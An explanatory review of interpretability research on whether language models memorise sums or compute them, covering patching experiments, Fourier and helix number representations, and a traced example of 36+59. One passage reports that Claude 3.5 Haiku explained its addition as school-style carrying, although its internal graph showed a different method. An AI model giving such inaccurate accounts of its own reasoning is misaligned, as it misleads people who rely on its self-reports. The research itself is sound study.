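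A collection of small mappings can amount to an algorithm. Suppose a network adds two binary numbers and writes the answer from right to left. To write the next digit, it needs the two input digits in that column and the carry, which it can work out from the previous column. If both input digits there were 1, there is a carry, and if both were 0, there isn't. If they differed, there is a carry exactly when the network wrote 0 in that column. Five digits therefore determine the next one, so a table of 32 entries, reused in every column, can add numbers of any length. Whether a mapping counts as a shortcut depends on whether the network reuses it in this way, and accuracy by position doesn't show whether it does.

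### Binary addition without a memorising phase

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a network to do this kind of addition. Both operands ran from 0 to 127, written as seven binary digits, and the network produced the eight digits of the answer starting with the units. It had about 701,000 parameters and no pretraining. Maltoni and Ferrara withheld a random quarter of the 16,384 possible pairs from training.

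The network learned to add in fewer than 50 epochs and got 100 percent of the withheld sums right. Its accuracy on training and withheld pairs rose together, so it did not memorise the training pairs first. Multiplication took about 250 epochs, and accuracy on withheld pairs reached 98.9 percent.

Maltoni and Ferrara also replaced the answers with random strings of eight binary digits, which a network can only memorise. After 1,000 epochs, the network had learned just 87.8 percent of the training pairs. The random answers contain about 98,000 bits (12,288 × 8), and even at the lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the network could store about 14 times as much, so training time, rather than capacity, limited it. Because memorising the table was far slower than learning to add, Maltoni and Ferrara concluded that memorisation is neither necessary nor efficient.

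This contradicts the idea that networks start by storing answers because that is easier than computing them. It doesn't quite contradict Deng and colleagues, because the shortcuts they describe are also more general than stored answers to whole problems. The network wrote one digit at a time, and a small lookup table for each column would have been enough to produce its answers.

Maltoni and Ferrara suggest instead that the network converts the digits into an internal representation of each number's size, calculates with that and converts the result back into digits. Their evidence comes partly from withholding sums from training in different ways.

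### Scattered pairs and whole regions

When researchers withhold pairs at random, the training data still cover the whole range of problems. In the experiment with modulo 113, each number occurred about 34 times as the first operand and about as often as the second. The network never saw some particular pair, but it saw both of its numbers many times, along with pairs very close to it. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore compared random withholding with two ways of withholding 4,096 related pairs:

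| Withheld pairs | Addition (%) | Multiplication (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random quarter | 100 | 98.9 |
| Pairs whose digits most resemble those of one particular pair | 100 | 97.5 |
| All pairs with both operands from 32 to 95 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

In the last row, every number still occurred in training, but numbers from 32 to 95 were never paired with each other. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that the network did worse because it had to calculate in a range of sizes missing from training. Withholding pairs with similar digits left no such gap, because those pairs are spread across many sizes.

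Another possible reason is that withholding this block also removed four of the sixteen possible combinations of leading digits, because the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose first two binary digits are 01 or 10. The other two methods removed none. A network that had learned separate rules for the leading digits could therefore fail here without representing size at all. The network can't have perfectly learned the 32-entry table and reused it in every column, because the missing combinations still occurred in lower columns and the table would have given 100 percent accuracy.

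Even 93.7 percent is far higher than a model that only stored whole sums could score, so the result is better evidence of an imperfect general method than of retrieval.

### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained networks on 10,000 problems that never included zero as an operand or as the whole answer. The problems joined two to four single-digit numbers with plus and minus signs, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero did occur as the last digit of answers like 10, so the networks had practice in writing the symbol. The test problems, such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, all included zero as an operand or as the whole answer.

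The researchers wanted to know whether pretraining on language helps, so they also needed pretraining text without arithmetic. They started from OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training text for GPT-2. They turned numbers below a million into words and removed any text that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", but kept dates and times in common formats. This left 45.1 percent of the documents. They pretrained one network the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the filtered text and another on unfiltered text. Two more networks, one of the same size and one much smaller, had no pretraining.

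None of these models learned to handle zero. Even as their accuracy on new problems without zero approached its maximum, their accuracy on problems with zero did not improve. Llama 3.2 and Pythia, two larger pretrained models with a billion parameters each, did no better when Zeng and colleagues gave them new tokens for the digits and signs.

When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the network pretrained on filtered text got more than 60 percent of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 percent. The same network without pretraining needed about twice as many of these problems to do as well. Since the filtered text contained almost no arithmetic, the advantage can't have come from stored sums.

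Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn. The network handled digits in the middle of the range best and 0 and 9 worst. In base 8, it did worst on 0 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the network interpolates. Its vector for a middle digit resembled those of several other digits, while its vectors for 0 and 9 resembled fewer.

This test is much harder than withholding scattered pairs because it removes every example of what an operand does. A network trained without 36 + 59 can still learn about 36 from 36 + 58 and about 59 from 35 + 59, but one trained without zero as an operand has no such examples for zero. The position of 10 between 9 and 11 in the answers is a clue to what 0 means, but training never requires the network to connect the 0 it writes with a 0 it has to add. Even a network with a flawless procedure for the digits 1 to 9 could fail because it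 hasn't learned what value the input 0 stands for. Failure on a withheld digit therefore says little about whether a network retrieves or computes, while success on scattered pairs is good evidence that it doesn't rely on entries for whole sums.

### Small networks and pretrained models

The experiments show that a transformer can learn to compute sums in a single forward pass, even when it has the capacity to memorise them. They don't show that pretraining teaches a model to do this. By the time Nanda and colleagues' network generalised, it had been trained only on its set of training pairs, about 10,000 times each. In pretraining, many sums appear only occasionally, between long stretches of unrelated text.

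Weight decay, which discourages memorising, also differs. Nanda and colleagues set it to 1, while Zeng and colleagues pretrained their language models with 0.1, which they describe as a standard choice. A table of common sums would also take up only a tiny part of a large model's capacity, so training is less likely to remove it, and the model could well keep it alongside a procedure.

The order of learning may even be reversed. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* reports that a network with 86 million parameters, trained on problems with written working, first learned to follow the written procedure and only later began to retrieve intermediate results without writing out the steps. The network correctly answered over 80 percent of problems outside its training data.

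We also shouldn't expect the trigonometric procedure to carry over unchanged to ordinary addition. Numbers modulo 113 form a circle, so rotation is a natural way to add them, but ordinary sums don't wrap around. Their last digits do repeat every ten numbers, and researchers have found periodic representations of numbers in pretrained models too. To learn how pretrained models use these representations, we have to intervene in the models themselves, because we can no longer withhold a problem such as 36 + 59 from their training.

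## Swapping operands inside a pretrained model

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one prompt to another, so we can use it to change the operands inside a pretrained model while it answers.

### Patching one activation at a time

We can use the prompts "36 + 59 =" and "21 + 17 =" to test what the MLP in layer 20 contributes at the equals sign.

1. We run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the vector that this MLP adds to the residual stream at the last position.
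2. We run the model on "36 + 59 =" and record the probabilities of both answers, 95 and 38.
3. We run "36 + 59 =" again, but replace the MLP's output with the stored vector. The later layers then work as usual on the altered residual stream.
4. We record the two probabilities again.

If this MLP's output helps to determine the answer, 38 should become more likely and 95 less likely. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, combine the two changes in one measure:

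effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(95) − P\*(95)) / P\*(95) ]

P is a probability before patching and P\* is the same probability afterwards. Suppose patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.1 to 2 percent and lowers that of 95 from 90 to 60 percent. The first term is 19, the second is 0.5, and the effect is 9.75. The model still answers 95, so a large effect doesn't mean the patch changed the answer. Stolfo and colleagues also measured differences in log-probability, which are less sensitive to small starting probabilities, and reached the same conclusions.

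### From the operands to the late layers

Stolfo and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J and repeated their tests on Pythia (2.8 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 billion), and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The prompts were questions such as "How much is 36 plus 59?", preceded by two solved examples. For each of the four basic operations and each of six phrasings, the researchers drew 50 pairs of problems. In most tests, the operands and answers were between 1 and 300, so each was a single token and the model answered in one forward pass.

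Patching had large effects in three parts of GPT-J. One was the first MLP layer at the operand positions, which is unsurprising because changing a number there is almost the same as typing a different number. The other two were the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20, both at the last position. This suggests that attention copies the operands to the last position and the MLPs there turn them into the answer.

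However, 36 + 59 and 21 + 17 differ in both their operands and their answers, so the effect of patching a late MLP could come from either. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the operands should still affect the model's output, but patching one that carries only the answer should not, because the answer is 32 in both problems.

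They then calculated what share of the total effect of all MLPs came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last position. They summed log(effect + 1) instead of the raw effects so that a few huge values wouldn't dominate.

| Model | Share of late MLPs, random pairs (%) | Share of late MLPs, same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8 | 4.5 |
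| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat | 33.5 | 7.4 |

When the answers were the same, the late MLPs lost most of their share of the effect in every model, so their output seems to contain the answer rather than the operands. The largest effects among the attention layers hardly changed, as we would expect if those layers carry the operands. The figures for LLaMA and Goat cover only problems with one-digit answers, because LLaMA's tokenizer splits longer numbers.

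The late MLPs also matter more once a model has learned a task. On three-operand problems, their share in Pythia was 13.5 percent. Fine-tuning on a small set of such problems raised the share to 24.7 percent and accuracy to about 40 percent. But the training could have given these layers either a better procedure or more stored answers.

### Comparison with copying and factual recall

Stolfo and colleagues patched GPT-J on two other tasks to test whether this path is specific to arithmetic. In one, the answer was a number in the prompt. An example of this type would be "Paul has 6 apples and 9 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs accounted for 8.7 percent of the effect on this task, compared with 40.2 percent in arithmetic, so predicting a number is not enough to involve them heavily.

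The second task was factual recall, such as naming the country whose capital is Paris. The share was only 4.2 percent, and the largest effects came from early MLPs at the position of the subject ("Paris" in this example).

Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most influential of the 4,096 dimensions in the MLP output of layer 19 across tasks. Half of the top 400 were the same when the same kind of arithmetic was written in digits and in words. The overlap was 22 to 23 percent between arithmetic and copying numbers, and 9 to 10 percent between arithmetic and factual recall, which is about what two random selections would share (9.8 percent).

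GPT-J handles sums and facts in different locations, but this may reflect how many items the answer depends on rather than whether the model retrieves it. A network can look up the country for Paris as soon as it has read "Paris", but it can look up the sum of 36 and 59 only at a position where both numbers are available. Retrieving a sum from a stored table would therefore have to happen later than retrieving a fact about one city. A fairer comparison would use facts about pairs, such as the distance between two towns.

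### Replacing one operand or the operator

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) changed one part of the problem at a time. Their model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, and it got 79 percent of the larger sums in their test right. For a prompt such as "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", they replaced activations with those from a prompt with one different operand (78 + 93) or the other operator (78 − 62). Patching with activations from another real input is also called interchange intervention.

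The researchers replaced the attention output at the last position in one layer at a time. Inserting the output for the minus sign in layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 percent. They conclude from the effects across layers that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the operands and the operator to the last position. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the later MLPs rely on this information.

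Baeumel and colleagues also tried to read the network's intermediate states by applying the unembedding step after each layer. A plus sign appeared with high probability in 97.6 percent of the larger sums, but only after the attention in layer 37, long after replacing the operator had begun to affect the answer. The model can therefore use information many layers before this method reveals it. The method also usually revealed only one of the two operands. The researchers take this as a sign that the model treats one operand as the input of a function and gradually transforms the other into the result, but the second operand may have been in a form that the unembedding step couldn't read.

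The correct answer became visible from about layer 26 for sums below 100 and around layers 35 to 40 for larger sums. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums. The earlier appearance of small sums would fit retrieval, but small numbers are also more common in text, so they could appear at earlier layers whatever method the model used.

### What a table of sums would do

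Patching allows a test that can't be done by changing the prompt. Suppose we give a model 36 + 59 and replace only its internal representation of 36 with its representation of 21 from 21 + 17. If the model now answers 80, it must have combined the inserted 21 with the 59 that was already there. Neither prompt has 80 as its answer, so the model can't be repeating an answer tied to the text of either one.

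The choice of the second prompt matters because if we took the 21 from 21 + 59, the answer 80 could mean either that we had replaced the operand or that we had copied the finished answer. Baeumel and colleagues' prompts have this weakness, because the new operand comes from 78 + 93, which is also the sum that the replacement produces. They patched layers well before the answer became visible, which makes copying less likely but doesn't exclude it.

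Even a clear 80 would not show that the model computes. A network could convert each number into an internal code and use the two codes to find an entry in a stored table. When we replace 36 with 21, it finds the entry for 21 and 59, which is 80. The table responds to every replacement of an operand exactly as long addition would:

| Replaced in 36 + 59 by its value from 21 + 17 | Answer from a stored table | Answer from long addition |
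|---|---|---|
| First operand | 80 | 80 |
| Second operand | 53 | 53 |
| Both operands | 38 | 38 |
| Only the carry from the units column | 95 | 85 |

Only the last row distinguishes long addition from a lookup table. Adding the units produces a carry in 36 + 59 but not in 21 + 17. If we remove the carry and change nothing else, long addition gives 85. A table has no carry to remove, so its answer stays at 95. No combination of the four operands gives 85 either. Evidence for computation has to come from changing a partial result like this one, which a table doesn't contain.

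The path Stolfo and colleagues found is therefore compatible with both accounts. Attention could bring the operands to the last position, and the late MLPs could then either retrieve the sum or compute it.

### Searching for a part that holds the carry

A network may spread the carry over many neurons that also represent other things, and is unlikely to keep it in a single neuron that we could replace. Suppose that two neurons encode the carry in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. Their values are 5 and 1 on one prompt, and 1 and 3 on another. To transfer only the carry from the second prompt to the first, we combine the second prompt's sum, which is 4, with the first prompt's difference, which is also 4. This gives new values of 4 and 0. Replacing either neuron alone would have changed both the sum and the difference.

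Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds such combinations automatically. We first write down a hypothetical procedure with a variable, here long addition with a carry. We also choose a layer and a position in the text. A matrix R then rotates the network's vector h into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the carry. We run the model on two sums, take those few coordinates from the second and the rest from the first, and rotate the result back:

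h_new = R⁻¹ [ carry coordinates of R h₂ , other coordinates of R h₁ ]

The later layers continue from h_new. R is random at first, and the answer is usually wrong. The search adjusts R, but not the model, until the model's answers match those of the hypothetical procedure with its carry replaced. The final score is the share of matching answers on pairs of sums that the search did not use.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of studying networks' internals, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the search to sums of numbers with up to two digits. In their example, the first sum, 17 + 25, has a carry and the second, 30 + 47, does not. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. They searched every layer at the last position and at the end of the second operand, using only problems that the model answered correctly.

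In the best layer, the score was 65 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 35 percent for Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's result as chance and Llama's as only a faint sign of success. A patch that did nothing would score about 25 percent, because half of the pairs were random and about half of those needed no change in the answer, while the other pairs always needed one. Llama's score is well above that, but far below what we would expect if the search had isolated the carry. The method did work in both models on multiple-choice questions, where it found a variable for the position of the correct option and scored 84 to 93 percent in the best layers.

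The difference between the two models may come from their tokenizers, since Llama's encodes 36 as one token and Gemma's splits it into two. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry, or may encode it in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

Dalton used a more elaborate version of the same search to try to control the carry in Olmo 3. It was trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums in which the replacement should change exactly one digit of the answer. It succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases, and in only 1.6 percent in an earlier version of the model, before preference training and reinforcement learning. The selected part took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions at that point in the network. A carry has only two possible values, so a search that needs half the vector and still usually fails has hardly isolated one. But Olmo 3 was writing out its working in these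 tests, so they are weak evidence about a single forward pass.

These failures are weak evidence for a stored table, because the search can only test the variable we propose, and a model could compute sums without a carry. A model that reads 36 as a single token doesn't have to add column by column, and the rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network uses no carry. Transformers can represent a carry, however. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) used activation patching to confirm one in small transformers trained on addition.

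### Alignments that fit any algorithm

A successful search would face a different objection. The search learns how to alter the network's state so that the answers match a proposed procedure, and it could succeed by supplying the procedure itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this is possible for any network and any algorithm for the task it solves, if we allow any reversible map instead of a rotation and make some fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different vectors in each layer, and that each layer has, for every possible answer, some vector that leads to it.

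This could happen with a network that retrieves 95 for 36 + 59 from a table. Its vector for 36 + 59 differs from its vectors for all other sums, so a flexible enough map can identify the sum and determine whether it has a carry. When we change the carry from 1 to 0, the map can produce the network's vector for 36 + 49. The network then retrieves 85, which is what long addition gives for 36 + 59 without the carry, even though the network itself has no carry.

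Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana", and looked for a variable that records the order of the two names. With a small neural network as the map, they got near-perfect scores on untrained Pythia models with random parameters. They also aligned the procedure with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task.

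One reply is to allow only simple maps. The searches by Mueller and colleagues and by Dalton both used rotations, which can't recognise individual sums as freely as a neural network can. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task and were nearly perfect only when it was fully trained. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. A network may also encode a variable in a way that a rotation misses. Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction intuitively appealing but admit that they can't justify it formally.

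The objection applies mainly to positive results, and the searches for a carry produced few. Llama's 65 percent is the one that needs checking. We could repeat the search with a meaningless variable that assigns 0 or 1 at random to each pair of last digits, and compute the answers as if that variable were the carry. If this search also scored close to 65 percent, Llama's result would not be evidence of a carry.

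The other reply is to test the map on cases that it couldn't have memorised. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map failed on the new names. For addition, we could fit the map on sums that contain neither 36 nor 59, and then use it to replace the carry in 36 + 59. A random split of the sums would be too weak a test, because 36 and 59 would still occur in other training sums and the map could be fitted to each number separately. If the map has found a real carry, it should work for the new numbers too, since 26 + 49 has the same last digits as 36 + 59 and also carries.

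Researchers can withhold numbers from the map in this way even when the model is pretrained, because they control the map's training. This can't establish whether the model saw 36 + 59 in pretraining, but the test doesn't depend on that. If replacing the carry turned 95 into 85 for numbers that the map had never handled, a stored entry for 36 + 59 would be a poor explanation, because that entry contains only 95.

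## Partial results on the way to the answer

A model can add without using a carry, so failed searches for a carry do not rule out other partial results. Other researchers started from how models represent numbers and found partial results that the school method of addition does not use. These include the rough size of the sum and whether it is even, neither of which a model would need if it looked up whole sums in a table.

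### Rough size and remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, phrased as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". It got 99.74 percent right on pairs withheld from the fine-tuning.

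When the unembedding step was applied after each layer, the answers between layers 20 and 30 were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. The study also measured how much each layer added to the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Other layers raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 or numbers near 108.

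Fourier analysis describes such a row of scores as a sum of waves. A wave with period 2 peaks at every second number, so it can mark the even numbers. A wave with period 10 can mark the numbers that end in 8. A wave with period 520 has a single broad peak and can only indicate roughly how large the answer is. Zhou and colleagues found strong waves with short periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In their example, the five largest waves together were enough to single out 108.

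To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They classified waves with periods up to about 10 as fast and longer ones as slow.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves (%) | Accuracy without fast waves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Attention layers | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right, so the example's 108 could become 118 or 58. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6, so 108 could become 106 or 111.

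Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out its remainders. The table supports the claim about MLP layers better than the claim about attention layers. Removing the fast waves from the MLP layers alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them after those in the attention layers are already gone lowers it by 51, so the MLP layers must also contribute to the remainders. Attention also brings the operands to the last position. If it carries their last digits as fast waves, removing those waves would delete the digits before any layer could add them.

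Filtering would cause the same damage if the network retrieved a whole sum that it had stored as a set of waves. A further experiment makes this unlikely, at least for a smaller model. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, on the addition problems without pretraining, and it reached only 54 percent accuracy on the withheld pairs. They then repeated the training with the pretrained model's initial token vectors, which they kept fixed, and started all other parameters from random values. Accuracy rose to 100 percent in each of five runs.

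The vector for 15 can hold information about 15, but not the sums of 15 and 260 other numbers in a form that a randomly initialised network could look up. So pretraining must have contributed a useful way of representing numbers rather than stored sums. About 80 percent of the withheld sums may have appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped, but that is too few to explain a perfect score.

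GPT-2-XL without pretraining still got 94.4 percent right. It showed no pronounced fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by exactly one, as we would expect from a network that had only learned to estimate size.

Most of this evidence comes from models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on addition, and the fine-tuning may have strengthened or created the division of labour. They also found the same fast waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, when the prompt included four solved examples. But they didn't report filtering the waves out of these prompted models, so we don't know how much the answers depend on them.

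### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models that had no extra training on sums. The test covered all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters got 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion got 98.0 percent.

They propose that the network's vector for a number a is approximately

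helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) has nine values. The first grows steadily with a. The other eight are cosine and sine pairs, and each pair gives a position on a circle that a goes round once every T numbers. The matrix C, which they fitted to the model's activations, maps these values into the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. With a single circle, the numbers would wind around a line like the thread of a screw, hence the name "helix".

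To add two numbers in this form, we add their positions on each circle. Nanda and colleagues' small network did the same thing with numbers modulo 113. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Steps in a full circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position after adding | Position of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, the same as 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, the same as 5 | 5 |
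| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The addition involves no carrying. On the circle of ten, adding 6 and 9 goes past the top and lands on 5, and the circle of a hundred gives the tens digit without using any information about that wraparound. The steadily growing component distinguishes 112 from 12, which share the same position on each circle.

Using several circles also makes the method tolerant of noise. On the circle of ten, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. On the circle of a hundred, 95 is only 3.6 degrees from 96, but the circle of ten already separates those two. The circle of a hundred only has to separate 95 from numbers with the same last digit, and the nearest of these, 85 and 105, are 36 degrees away. So neither position has to be very exact. A straight line tolerates much less noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997),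 but when they added numbers along it, they got fewer than 20 percent of the sums below 100 right. GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right.

### How much the helix explains

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit doesn't prove that it does. They gave GPT-J a sum with a different first operand, replaced the vector at that operand's position with the one for the original operand, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They then repeated this with the fitted helix in place of the real vector.

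| What they inserted | Rise in the answer's score | Share of the full effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 | 100 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 82 |
| Best nine directions from a standard statistical summary | 6.13 | 73 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37 |

Each figure is for the layer where that replacement worked best. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the entire vector.

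Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the activations for single numbers, without reference to any sum. The helix still worked for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no effect on the answers. Sutter and colleagues' objection, that a flexible enough map can supply the procedure it is supposed to find, is therefore weak here.

For addition, the helix leaves about 14 percent of the effect unexplained. For some other tasks, it is a worse description than the statistical summary. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, for example, the helix recovered 5.16 of 7.86 points, while the summary recovered 6.65. GPT-J's representations of numbers therefore have structure that the helix does not capture, and multiplication seems to depend on it more than addition does.

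At the equals sign, the vector for 36 + 59 resembles the helix of 95. This doesn't show that the model computed the sum, because a network that had stored whole sums as helices would have the helix of 95 there too. The neurons that lead to the answer are better evidence of computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons, with all others fixed at their average activity, were enough to get 80 percent of their prompts right. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with the operands and the sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Such a neuron is useful for thousands of sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of the performance it had with these neurons alone.

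In their account, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J mostly copy the operands' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. They could not fully explain the middle step, which matters most for computation. They suspect that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network trained on modular addition, but could not isolate such a calculation. The helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the three models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified procedure.

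Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too small and 27.9 percent were 10 too large. Forgotten carries are an unlikely cause, because sums with a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too small than among the other mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead trace these errors to the model's final scores for possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the correct answer is 95. Smaller numbers generally score slightly higher, which makes 85 a more common mistake than 105.

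These errors don't rule out retrieval, but they weaken the older argument that mistakes of this size show a failed attempt to carry. The pattern is common. Zhou and colleagues report that the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on the sums they tested were all multiples of 10.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Interpretability researchers have traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They divided the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable property of the text. They then drew a graph of how the features affected one another and the answer.

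The graph contains two main paths. In the first, features for the operands' approximate sizes activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for the operands' last digits activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

Neither path gives the sum on its own, but if "near 92" means 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

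The first path must use more precise information than the operands' tens digits. 36 + 59 and 31 + 54 have the same tens digits, and both answers end in 5, but the first is 95 and the second is 85. School addition accounts for this difference with a carry, but this procedure relies on the estimate, which must therefore reflect that 36 and 59 are in the upper halves of the thirties and fifties.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the addition method taught in school, including carrying the 1, but the graph showed no such steps. A model can learn from textbooks how people explain addition and still add in a different way, so its explanation is poor evidence of its method.

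The feature for last digits 6 and 9 also became active in text with no plus sign. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute when a measurement would end. The measurement had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so it was due to end at minute 45. Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which is 1995 for volume 36.

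Suppressing the feature in the citation had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it weakened the later features for the sum enough to change the prediction. Replacing the feature with the one for last digits 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The range of texts in which the feature is active is as important as the intervention, because this change alone could have another explanation. Volume 39 is from 1998, so a model with a stored list of volumes and years might give the same answer if the intervention had turned 36 into 39. But an entry in a list of journal volumes would not be expected to be active in a table of observations or in 36 + 59.

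The model can also use a sum as a partial result of a longer calculation. Given a line of code that tests the value of (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly continued with 27. The feature for 4 + 5 tended to make the model answer 9, but together with features for the rest of the expression, it also activated features that led to 27. The evidence for this example comes from the graph alone. Each graph describes a single prompt, so the graphs show how the model can add, but not how often it adds this way.

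### A small table inside a larger procedure

The model retrieves the last digit using a feature for 6 and 9 that is like an entry in a table. The model has learned that these two digits lead to a 5, and nothing in the graph suggests that it calculates the 5 by counting or any other means.

To add 36 and 59, the model retrieves one entry for 6 and 9 and another for "near 36 plus near 60", then computes 95 from them rather than retrieving it. It uses each entry for many pairs of numbers, though not the same ones, and only the combination of the two is specific to 36 and 59. Whether the model "retrieves" or "computes" therefore depends on whether we are talking about the digits or the numbers.

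A model can learn the entry for 6 and 9 from other sums, such as 46 + 29 or 16 + 79. A model with two such paths could therefore get 36 + 59 right even if that sum never occurred in the training text, provided that similar sums had trained its estimate of the answer's size. A frequency gap could also be small in a model that relies on stored entries at every step, because the entries are for digits and all ten digits are common.

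### One group of neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found that models divide the work on three-digit sums differently. They mainly studied OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). These models write a three-digit number as one token, so they must produce all its digits in one forward pass.

They looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on the digits in a particular column. For the units column, they grouped sums such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both require 7 + 1. A neuron scored highly if its activity varied little within such groups and a lot between them. They used these scores to select separate sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds.

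They then transferred one set's activity from one sum to another. In their example, the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer becomes 573, with only the last digit taken from the second sum. In the actual test pairs, the two sums had one operand in common and none involved a carry. These are the percentages of cases in which the answer changed in exactly the intended digit:

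| Model | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

The separation is real but incomplete. When Baeumel and colleagues exchanged the units neurons in the smaller Llama model, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other combinations of the two answers' digits gained 18 in total, mostly for answers in which the tens digit also changed. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers that did not combine the two answers' digits. The sets of neurons are also large. They included on average 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer of this model, so an exchange replaces much of what the layer does.

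A test with carries is more revealing. Baeumel and colleagues again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the exchange had in effect changed the second operand from 231 to 235, both a table of whole sums and school addition would give 582. If it had changed only the last digit of the answer, the result would be 572. Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained the most probability, far more than answers like 582. An exchange in the tens column had a similar result.

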